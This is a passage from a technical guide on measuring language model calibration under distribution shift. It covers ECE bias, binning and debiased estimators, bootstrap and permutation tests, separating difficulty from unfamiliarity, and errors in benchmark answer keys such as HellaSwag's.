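| True gap on both sets | ECE on 2,000 familiar questions | ECE on 200 shifted questions |
|---|---|---|
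| 0 | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.082 |
| 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.153 |

In the first row, ECE triples although the model is perfectly calibrated on both sets. The bias almost disappears in the last row, because noise rarely reverses such a large gap between confidence and accuracy, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, also found that the bias is worst for the best-calibrated models, using simulations based on image classifiers.

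Lower accuracy on the shifted set can also raise the ECE expected from sampling noise, since the variance p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5. A calibrated model that is right half the time would have an average ECE of 0.089 on 200 questions. To equalise the sample sizes, the team can draw many random sets of 200 from its familiar questions and average their ECEs. This doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, so the familiar and shifted sets also need separate chance floors.

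*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects ECE on WinoBias, a pronoun test for gender bias. Mean ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500, as we would expect when the true error is large. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 understates the variation between independent samples, because the sets of 500 all came from the same 771 sentences and overlapped heavily.

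### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) used equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, because confidence on four-option questions rarely falls below 0.25, which would leave the lowest equal-width bins nearly empty. It set the number of bins by Sturges' rule, log₂N + 1 rounded up, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions.

Fewer, wider bins reduce noise but let more opposite errors cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They also proved that even then, for any fixed set of bins, there is a case where the measured error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins rises with the number of answers.

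Equal-mass bins also worked better than equal-width ones in their simulations, for every binned estimator they tried. But they measured squared error, where a bin of two answers contributes as much expected noise as a bin of 200 with the same accuracy. Ordinary ECE gives sparse bins less influence, so equal-mass bins probably have a smaller advantage with it.

The number of bins matters little when miscalibration is severe. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3's ECE on non-English exam questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with 10 to 25 bins. Small differences in ECE are more sensitive to the number of bins. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had a lower ECE than a probe on 842 test items, by 0.013 with 15 bins but only 0.001 with ten. Both ECEs were at most 0.05, close to what sampling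 noise alone would produce for a calibrated score spread evenly over the bins.

### Estimators that reduce the bias

**Subtracting the expected noise.** Kumar and colleagues studied a correction from weather forecasting that applies to squared gaps:

debiased squared error = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × [(acc(b) − conf(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1)]

The subtracted term estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce. Suppose 15 of 20 answers at confidence 0.85 are right. The squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0099, so almost nothing remains. In the 100-answer example, the correction lowers the total from 0.0068 to 0.0007.

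The method assumes that answers are independent and that confidence takes a limited set of values, none of them very rare. If confidence varies continuously, the method still misses errors that cancel within bins. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the number needed for the uncorrected estimate grows with the number of bins itself. When they repeatedly sampled an image classifier's results, the corrected estimate came closer than the uncorrected one to the full-data value, especially with many bins or few images.

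They also proposed a correction for ordinary ECE, which they describe as heuristic. It redraws each bin's share of correct answers from a normal distribution around the observed share, measures how much ECE rises on average, and subtracts that rise. It was more accurate than uncorrected ECE in their image tests, but it removes only 41% of the bias when the model is calibrated. This is because redrawing doubles the variance of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, which raises the expected ECE by a factor of √2. A calibrated model tested on 200 questions still has an average corrected ECE of about 0.042.

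Roelofs and colleagues' estimator, ECE-sweep, starts with one equal-mass bin and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next more confident one. The method assumes that more confident answers are at least as likely to be right as less confident ones. In simulations fitted to ten image classifiers, its average absolute bias was 31% lower than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, but the debiased estimator did better when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

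*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its language model measurements, but the method's assumption can fail badly. For the earlier model, which was right on 90% of answers at confidence 0.81 and 80% at 0.89, the sweep would stop at a single bin and give an ECE of 0, even though both groups are off by nine points.

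**Smoothing.** *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidence values, so an answer's effect no longer changes abruptly when its confidence crosses a bin edge. Lane explains that the method smooths the differences between correctness and confidence and sets the width of the smoothing equal to the resulting error, so the user has nothing to tune. Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that the result is a consistent measure of calibration. It is a different quantity from ECE, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

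Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, show that computing ECE amounts to fitting a curve to the test answers and measuring its distance from the diagonal. Like any curve fitted and judged on the same data, it partly fits noise. They suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which tests how well the curve predicts answers left out of the fit.

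Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, also change what is computed from the curve. They split the test answers into five parts, fit a correction on four, and apply it to the fifth, taking each part in turn. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the estimate is

V-ECE = (1/N) × sum over i of s_i × (y_i − c_i)

where s_i is 1 if the correction would raise confidence c_i, −1 if it would lower it, and 0 if it would leave it alone. If answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time and the correction lowers their confidence, they contribute 0.1 on average. If the model is calibrated, the correction learns only noise, which does not carry over to the held-out answers, and the average contribution is 0.

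A correction in the wrong direction lowers the estimate, so if the answers are independent, V-ECE is on average no higher than the true error, though a single estimate can be. Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of ordinary calibration error and was significantly more accurate than smooth ECE. But plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins did about as well, and a version of V-ECE with a simpler correction did slightly better. None of the classifiers was a language model, and most were already well calibrated.

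For most language model tests, equal-mass ECE with a simulated chance floor is a reasonable default, with the debiased squared error as a check. V-ECE is worth adding when the test has thousands of questions.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a metric would vary if the test set contained different questions from the same source. Ferrer and Ramos describe the basic method, which needs one change when each question has several answers:

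1. **Group related answers.** Put all answers to one question in the same group, along with those to related questions, as when splitting the data.
2. **Resample the groups.** Draw as many groups as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement. A group drawn twice counts twice.
3. **Recompute the metric** on all the answers in the drawn groups.
4. **Repeat about 2,000 times.** The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form a 95% interval.

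Resampling single answers would make the interval too narrow. Suppose a model answers 200 questions ten times each, and the correctness of answers to the same question has a correlation of 0.6. For estimating accuracy, the 2,000 answers are equivalent to only 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 312, independent ones. Treating all 2,000 as independent would make the interval about 2.5 times too narrow.

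Ferrer and Ramos add that a confidence correction fitted to the test answers must be refitted in every resample, while one fitted on separate data stays fixed.

This method works for the signed gap, the Brier score and usually AUROC, but it can mislead for ECE because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the data. For a calibrated model with 200 questions, the resampled ECEs average about 0.10, further from the true value of 0 than the original 0.071. The interval will also almost never include 0.

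Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, confirmed in simulations that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely when calibration error is small. Their alternative uses a debiased estimate of the squared calibration error and accounts for how that estimate behaves differently in calibrated and miscalibrated models. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while theirs was 0 to 8.3%, which includes zero.

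They also tested four language models' stated confidence on 100 business ethics questions. Three models had ECEs of 7% to 14% with 20 bins, but none was significantly miscalibrated. That does not show that they were calibrated, because a test with 100 questions can detect only large calibration errors. The theory behind the interval also assumes that confidence is spread over its full range, which is rarely true of stated confidence.

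### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the comparison should keep their answers paired. A paired bootstrap does this by computing the metric for both models on each resample of the questions and recording the difference. If the 95% interval for the difference excludes 0, the models differ by more than sampling noise would readily explain.

Pairing two models' scores by question reduces the noise in their difference because both models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Suppose each model's squared error has a standard deviation of 0.25 across 500 questions, and the two models' squared errors have a correlation of 0.7. The standard error of the difference in Brier score is 0.009 with pairing and 0.016 without it.

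Differences in ECE need more care, because the bias does not cancel. In the table for familiar and shifted sets, a calibrated model and one with a true gap of 0.05 would average 0.071 and 0.082 on 200 questions, so a real difference of 0.05 would look like 0.011. A permutation test at least avoids mistaking unequal bias for a difference between identical models:

1. Compute the difference in ECE between the two models.
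2. For each question, swap the models' results with probability one half, keeping each confidence with its own correctness mark. If there are several answers per question, swap them all together.
3. Recompute the difference, and repeat 10,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of repetitions whose difference is at least as large as the original, ignoring its sign.

The test's null hypothesis is that the two models' results are interchangeable on every question. A small p-value can therefore come from a difference in accuracy or in calibration, so studies should report the signed gap and Brier score with it. A study that compares many pairs of models should also correct for the number of tests, as Dai and Wang did when comparing confidence scales.

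### Stated confidence with only a few values

The models that Dai and Wang tested stated their confidence using only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and mostly just three. Using fewer values reduces the bias that sampling noise adds to ECE. On 200 questions with accuracy near 0.8, a calibrated model that uses three values equally often would average an ECE of 0.039, compared with 0.071 for one whose confidence fills ten bins. So stated confidence can appear better calibrated than token probabilities just because it takes fewer values.

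Equal-mass bins create a different problem because they may split answers with identical confidence across bins, which can never lower ECE and often raises it. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), switching to equal-mass bins raised the ECE of Claude Fable 5.1's stated confidence from 0.073 to 0.123, while the ECE of a model with nearly continuous confidence barely changed, from 0.157 to 0.154. The paper concludes that round numbers accounted for part of the stated-confidence models' apparent advantage. Split ties could also have contributed to the increase, depending on how the code handled them.

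It is simpler to give each common value its own bin and merge the rare ones with their neighbours. Kumar and colleagues' debiased estimator suits this case well because it was designed for a limited set of values. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) develops a calibration test for continuous confidence, but recommends classical tests when confidence takes discrete values.

An exact binomial test can check each confidence value the model states often. In the 100-answer example, 42 of the 50 answers at 0.95 were right. If each had a 95% chance of being right, the probability of 42 or fewer would be 0.3%, or about 1% after multiplying by three because three values were tested. The model is very probably overconfident at 0.95, although its overall ECE could easily be due to chance. The test is of little use at a stated 100%, because a single wrong answer rules out perfect calibration. The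 share of right answers and its interval are more informative there.

### How many questions are enough

These figures assume independent questions, accuracy near 0.8 and, for ECE, ten equally filled bins. The sample sizes include the 300 new questions and the 1,267 WinoGrande questions from the earlier worked example.

| Questions | Average ECE if calibrated | ECE exceeded 5% of the time if calibrated | 95% margin for the signed gap |
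|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | ±0.078 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.082 | ±0.045 |
| 1,267 | 0.028 | 0.040 | ±0.022 |
| 2,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | ±0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | ±0.008 |

Roelofs and colleagues simulated how often a test based on ECE would detect miscalibration. With fewer than 500 answers, the test reliably detected only calibration errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. Overall overconfidence is easier to detect, because the signed gap is computed without bins and isn't biased upward. Detecting a signed gap of 5 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 500 questions, and detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 3,100. A test on the 300 new questions could therefore detect overconfidence of 10 points but would usually miss overconfidence of 3 points.

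## Comparing results before and after the shift

Suppose a model answers 85% of familiar questions correctly with mean confidence 87%, and 60% of shifted questions correctly with mean confidence 78%. Its signed confidence gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 18. ECE would rise too, because it is never smaller than the size of the signed gap. But the rise in ECE would not show whether accuracy or confidence had changed, or in which direction.

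### Splitting the change in two

The change in the gap has two parts:

change in signed gap = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy = (−9) − (−25) = 16 points

Confidence moved in the right direction, but it fell only 9 points while accuracy fell 25. It would have had to fall to 62% to keep the gap at 2 points. Other outcomes from the same starting point need a different reading:

| Accuracy after the shift | Mean confidence after | Signed gap | What happened |
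|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | +18 | Confidence fell too little |
| 60% | 62% | +2 | Confidence kept pace with accuracy |
| 80% | 98% | +18 | Confidence rose while accuracy fell slightly |
| 97% | 79% | −18 | Accuracy rose while confidence fell |

Three of these rows could have the same ECE of 0.18, even though confidence is too low in the last one and too high in the other two. With 500 independent questions in each set, the 95% margin of error on the 16-point change is about ±5 points.

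A rise in ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Adding answer options slightly raised GPT-4o's ECE on TriviaQA, and Chhikara attributes this to inflated confidence. But GPT-4o got only 4.5% of those questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of the resulting ECE of 0.083, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.038.

### Calibration under growing distortion

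Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, gave the best-known demonstration that calibration worsens with shift. They trained image classifiers with several methods and tested them on images distorted by 16 effects, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion grew, whatever the training method. Good calibration on the original images did not usually carry over to the distorted ones.

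Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number fitted to familiar data, worked well on the original images and under slight distortion, but its ECE rose sharply under stronger distortion. In a separate test on predicting clicks on adverts, it gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks performed best under shift in most of the tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

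The evidence from text was more limited. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested it on posts about ten other topics. Every answer was wrong because the classifier could choose only from the original ten topics, so the test mainly measured whether it became less confident.

A blurred image is unlike the training images, but it also contains less information. The experiments therefore combine the effects of less familiar and harder inputs, and don't show how much each contributes. The same doubt applies to Desai and Durrett's finding that calibration was worse on HellaSwag than on SWAG, since HellaSwag is also much harder.

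### Why difficulty alone can produce overconfidence

In the opening example, confidence fell 0.36 points for each point of accuracy lost. If that rate held at every level of difficulty, the gap in percentage points would be

signed gap = 56.4 − 0.64 × accuracy

The model would be overconfident by 31 points on a set where it got 40% right, calibrated where it got 88% right, and underconfident by 4 points where it got 95% right. The formula doesn't include familiarity, so harder questions from the familiar source would produce the same overconfidence as the shifted set.

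Psychologists found this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the statistical explanation that difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only through a noisy judgement of difficulty, so confidence changes less. They add that training on human preferences may raise confidence further if people prefer confident answers.

A calibrated model can show the effect too. In the earlier example of covariate shift, a confidence of 0.8 was calibrated on an even mix of two types of question, but ten points too high on the harder type and ten points too low on the easier one. Some overconfidence is therefore normal on questions selected for being hard. The relevant result in a study of shift is whether the gap between confidence and accuracy changes at a given difficulty.

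### Varying difficulty while the task stays fixed

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, which means that they published their planned analysis in advance. They tested 11 models on six question sets. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but that average hides errors in opposite directions. GPT-4o's results on four of the sets illustrate this:

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
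|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic problems | 36% | 86% | +50 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | +8 |
| SAT reading questions | 93% | 79% | −14 |
| SciQ, science questions | 97% | 92% | −5 |

A different mix of sets would have given a different average. Difficulty also depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the same logic problems right, with a mean confidence of 98%. Difficulty does not fully explain the results, because GPT-4o was more underconfident on the reading questions than on the slightly easier science ones. The sets also differ in subject, length and number of options, any of which could affect confidence.

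To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. For a guess k and a margin of r years, it is

P(death within r years of k) = sum over ages i from k − r to k + r of S_i × q_i

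where S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i and q_i is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday. Because this gives a probability for each guess, the comparison avoids the sampling noise that comes from marking single answers right or wrong.

With a margin of one year, the hardest level, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 46 percentage points higher, at 80.5%, while the probability of being right was 82 points higher, at 92.0%.

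The effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured it as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is 0 if confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and 1 if it doesn't adjust at all. (The slope in the opening example is 0.64.) Reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the other chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

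Memorised life tables could explain part of the reasoning models' advantage, but probably not all of it. An automated judge found strong signs of specific table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and in none of Claude Haiku 3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7, also a reasoning model, showed such signs in only one of 751 replies but still had a slope of 0.18.

Difficulty is also unusually easy to detect in LifeEval, because each question includes the margin. It is rarely possible to tell from a trivia question how obscure its answer is. The reasoning models' good results may therefore not carry over to questions whose difficulty is hidden.

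### Newer models

The pattern persists in models released since that study. Bhattacharyya and colleagues divided their 38 tasks into a standard group, taken from BIG-Bench, and a hard group, taken from benchmarks meant to challenge the strongest models. The gap was larger on the hard group for all 12 models, including these three:

| Model | Signed gap, standard tasks | Signed gap, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
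| GPT-5.2 mini | +11 | +37 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −3 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +10 | +34 |

The exact sizes are uncertain because the analysis rescaled the models' 1-to-10 confidence ratings and treated them as probabilities. The hard tasks also differ from the standard ones in content, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested recent models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style text questions, and MMMU-Pro, which adds images. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated on the text questions but was overconfident by 10 points on the questions with images. All eight models tested with images were overconfident, one by 60 points.

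Confidence also far exceeded accuracy in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its mean forecast was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. The 50% cutoff exaggerates the gap somewhat, because problems whose chances the model overestimated were more likely to meet it. The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71, so they could help a mathematician decide which to try first.

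Models are not always overconfident on hard questions. The private benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues includes questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better-calibrated models often stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing one of four options, and were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types. This fits the idea that models lower their confidence enough when the wording shows that they can't know the answer, but too little when the difficulty is hidden.

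### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

If the gap is larger on the shifted set, the experimenter should check whether equally hard familiar questions produce the same gap. Each of the three main ways to do this leaves something uncontrolled.

**Matching on accuracy.** The aim is to find familiar questions on which the model's expected accuracy is also 60%. Discarding right answers from the familiar results until accuracy falls to 60% creates overconfidence artificially. Suppose the model got 850 of 1,000 familiar questions right, with mean confidence 88.5% on those and 78.5% on the 150 it got wrong. Keeping all the wrong answers and a random 225 of the right ones gives an accuracy of 60% and a mean confidence of 84.5%. The gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 2 points to 24.5, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

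The measure of difficulty therefore must not use the tested model's own answers to those questions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's difficulty as the share of other models that get it wrong. On two sets of mathematics problems, the error rates of eight models correlated at 0.35 and 0.54 with difficulty ratings derived from human data, so the measure captures only part of what makes a problem hard for people.

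If the shifted questions are also unfamiliar to the reference models, those models' error rate will partly reflect unfamiliarity rather than difficulty, and matching on it will remove some of the effect the experimenter is looking for. For a model fine-tuned on WinoGrande, models without that fine-tuning would be good reference models.

When the same questions are asked in different formats, each question serves as its own control. Chhikara asked GPT-4o the same SimpleQA questions with and without answer options, so the large fall in its ECE came from adding the options. *BAS* (2026) reports near-zero ECE for large models on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, and ECEs of 49% to 84% for all models on SimpleQA's short-answer questions. Those two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone.

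One rewording per question is not enough. In an example from Bao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B correctly answered the original version of a problem about complex numbers. Over seven versions with the same meaning, it was right twice, wrong three times and gave no readable answer twice. Averaging over several versions of each question reduces the noise that comes from wording.

Irrelevant files can make the same question harder to answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each, first with only the relevant files and then with many irrelevant files added. GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, while its mean confidence stayed near 98%. Claude Fable 5's mean confidence fell from about 92% to 88%, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy still grew from 2 points to 8. With so few questions,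 these changes could be noise, and the grader rejected some right answers, which inflates every gap. A larger version of the test would still measure the effect of a harder search, not of unfamiliar questions.

**Comparing within difficulty bands.** This method uses all the questions. The experimenter sorts both sets into bands using an outside measure of difficulty and compares the gap within each band. These invented figures are consistent with the opening example:

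| Band | Share of familiar set | Familiar accuracy, confidence | Familiar gap | Share of shifted set | Shifted accuracy, confidence | Shifted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 95%, 91% | −4 | 10% | 92%, 91% | −1 |
| Medium | 30% | 75%, 83% | +8 | 40% | 67%, 81% | +14 |
| Hard | 10% | 55%, 75% | +20 | 50% | 48%, 73% | +25 |
| All | 100% | 85%, 87% | +2 | 100% | 60%, 78% | +18 |

If the familiar gaps had stayed the same in every band, the shifted set's harder mix would have produced a gap of

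0.1 × (−4) + 0.4 × 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.8 points

So 10.8 of the 16 extra points come from having more hard questions, and 5.2 remain after accounting for difficulty. Weighting the bands by the familiar mix instead leaves 4.1. Either figure estimates the effect of unfamiliarity only if the bands capture difficulty well and no other factor, such as the number of options, has changed.

The bands also need enough questions. If the familiar set were the 1,267 WinoGrande evaluation questions, the hard band would hold about 127, and its accuracy would have a margin of error of about ±9 points.

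A model's own difficulty ratings are a poor basis for grouping problems by difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models graduate economics problems with and without a misleading detail and grouped the problems by the models' ratings. The ratings identified the hardest problems but otherwise barely tracked success. The misleading detail hurt performance most on the problems the models had rated easy.

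Confidence should be measured the same way before and after the shift, because some measures respond to difficulty more than others. Bao and colleagues found that disagreement between answers to reworded questions correlated with difficulty at 0.53 to 0.56, while the average uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities correlated at only 0.24 to 0.26.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

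A team often has many questions from a new source but no answer key. If the model were calibrated on those questions, its mean confidence would equal its accuracy, so the team could estimate accuracy from mean confidence. In the opening example, this estimate would be 78% when the true figure is 60%. The error is always the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the estimate is good only when that gap is close to zero.

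*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proposes a method that does not need calibrated confidence, called average thresholded confidence:

1. On labelled familiar questions, find the confidence threshold that has as many answers below it as the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong 15% of the time, 15% of its answers should fall below the threshold.
2. Count the share of answers to the shifted questions that fall below the same threshold. That share is the predicted error rate.

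If the threshold were 0.72 and 38% of the shifted answers fell below it, the method would predict an accuracy of 62%, which is much closer to the true 60% than the mean confidence of 78% is. The method worked for neural networks on a wide range of shifts, but it depends on the right threshold staying the same. It also requires confidence to vary. In Sánchez's test with only the relevant files, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. If a model uses only a few round numbers, there may be no threshold that matches its error rate.

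In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) instead look for a labelled set that resembles the unlabelled one. They distort labelled images at several strengths and fit a temperature to each distorted set. They then apply the temperature from the set whose mean confidence is closest to that of the unlabelled images. The method worked well on images, including with types of distortion absent from the labelled sets.

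A language model can have similar mean confidence on two datasets but very different accuracy. In the study by Michael and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had a mean confidence of 91% on BoolQ and 90% on the logic problems, but it answered 79% of the BoolQ questions correctly and only 38% of the logic problems. A calibration fitted on BoolQ would have left the model severely overconfident on the logic problems. Pure concept shift changes neither the questions nor the model's confidence, so no method that uses only these can detect it.

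Labelling a small random sample is safer. Choi and colleagues use confidence only to divide the answers into groups. They label a random sample from each group and combine the results:

estimated accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × (share right in the group's labelled sample)

This works even if the confidence numbers are badly calibrated, because the accuracy estimate comes from the labels. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark was 80.5%, and estimates from 200 labels had a typical error of 2.5 points when each group's sample was proportional to its size. Taking equal samples from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because small groups got too many of the labels and large groups too few.

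A simple random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so most of the benefit comes from the labels and only a little from the grouping. Calculating the model's mean confidence over all its answers requires no labels, so the same 200 labeled answers would also give the signed gap to within about 5 points, which is enough to detect the 18-point gap in the opening example.

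## Wrong, ambiguous and nearly solved questions in common-sense benchmarks

Every metric described so far depends on the answer key being correct. When the key is wrong, a right answer given with high confidence counts as an overconfident mistake. The problem grows as models improve, because faulty questions then account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

### What a wrong answer key does to the metrics

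Consider a calibrated model that answers four-option questions with confidence 0.97. Suppose 5% of the questions have a wrong key, which names one of the three wrong options at random. On the other 95%, the model scores 97%. On a question with a wrong key, it scores only if it makes a mistake and picks the very option that the key names, which happens 0.03 × 1/3 = 1% of the time. Its measured accuracy is

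0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.922

so the model appears overconfident by 4.8 percentage points.

For k options, true accuracy a and a share e of wrong keys, measured accuracy falls by

e × (ka − 1) / (k − 1)

Wrong answer keys don't lower the expected accuracy of a model that guesses at random, because it is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. With four options and 5% wrong keys, a model with 60% accuracy loses 2.3 points and one with 97% accuracy loses 4.8. The high-confidence points on a reliability diagram therefore fall the most, as they would if the model were overconfident. If 1% of the keys were wrong in the familiar set and 5% in the shifted set, the signed gap between the 97% model's confidence and accuracy would grow by 3.8 points even if its behaviour didn't change.

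Wrong keys distort ranking even more. In the example, 7.8% of answers are marked wrong, but 62% of those are actually right. A model with the same accuracy whose confidence ranked every actually right answer above every actually wrong one would have an AUROC of only about 0.69, if the key errors were unrelated to its confidence.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and read every answer that the automatic marking had rejected. Some differed from the answer key only in form, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". In another case the key was wrong: it credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the rejected answer, eight, was right. After they corrected the marking and removed one disputed question, accuracy rose from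 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5. The corrections could only raise the scores, because they checked only answers marked wrong.

Errors in real answer keys are not random, and some models reproduce them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) studied 114 models on seven benchmarks. On questions whose keys appeared to be wrong, one reward model (a model trained to score answers) agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have contained the questions, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmarks. Agreeing with wrong keys makes a model look more accurate than it is, which can hide overconfidence.

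Wrong labels in the data used for fitting, by contrast, lower confidence relative to accuracy. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports on classifiers trained on corrupted labels, with a temperature fitted to labels from the same corrupted file. Without corruption, mean confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy. With 10% of labels wrong, it was 4.6 points below, and with 20% wrong, it was 12.3 points below. ECE barely changed at the 10% level, from 7.0% to 6.4%, because overconfidence had turned into underconfidence of similar size. Each level of corruption had only one run, but confidence shifted in the same direction at every level.

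### An audit of HellaSwag

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to examine all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions. The model received each question with its official answer and assessed its grammar, its coherence and how well each option fitted. Two people labelled 100 of the questions for comparison.

| Gemini's finding | Share of questions | Gemini's agreement with each person | Agreement between the people |
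|---|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong option is incoherent in itself | 85.1% | 79%, 47% | 40% |
| Another option fits as well as the official answer | 8.0% | 3%, 3% | 7% |
| Another option fits best | 1.1% | 89%, 95% | 86% |

The agreement figures in the middle row measure how much the lists of alternatives overlapped. The overlap was so small that Chizhov and colleagues considered the judgement too subjective for further analysis, which makes the 8.0% a rough guess. The 1.1% has better support, although Gemini had the official answer and may have been biased towards it. The two people chose different best endings for 14% of their sample, which suggests that more than 1.1% of the questions are open to dispute. They also disagreed about which wrong options were incoherent, but there is little doubt about some, such as an ending that recommends a choice of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car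 seats.

If the 8.0% figure were accurate, ambiguous questions would distort the signed gap more than wrong keys do. Suppose a question has two equally good endings, the key names one of them at random, and a model picks one of the two 97% of the time. Its answer would match the key 48.5% of the time. Option probabilities of 0.485 for each ending would be calibrated, but a stated confidence of 0.97 would look 48.5 points too high, even if 97% of the model's answers were acceptable. If such questions made up 8% of the test, they would add 3.9 points to the signed gap, while wrong keys on 1.1% of questions would add about 1 point.

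### Options that give the answer away

Chizhov and colleagues also removed the context from every HellaSwag question, leaving only the four endings. Across ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, an average of 68% of predictions stayed the same. All ten models chose the right ending without the context on 18% of the questions.

An unchanged prediction does not prove that the model ignored the context, since the context and the style of the endings can point to the same answer. Accuracy shows more directly what the context adds. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 saw all four endings together, it scored 92% with the context and 70% without. OLMo 2, of the same size, fell from 86% to 50%. Tests with another model, Gemma 3 12B, covered two more benchmarks:

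| Benchmark | Guessing | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79% | 65% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86% | 77% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 59% | 50% |

WinoGrande's options are single words, so they offer little to choose between once the sentence is gone.

Chizhov and colleagues doubt that memorised questions explain the HellaSwag result, because models often made the same wrong choice with and without the context. Correct endings taken from WikiHow may still be more familiar to the models than the wrong endings.

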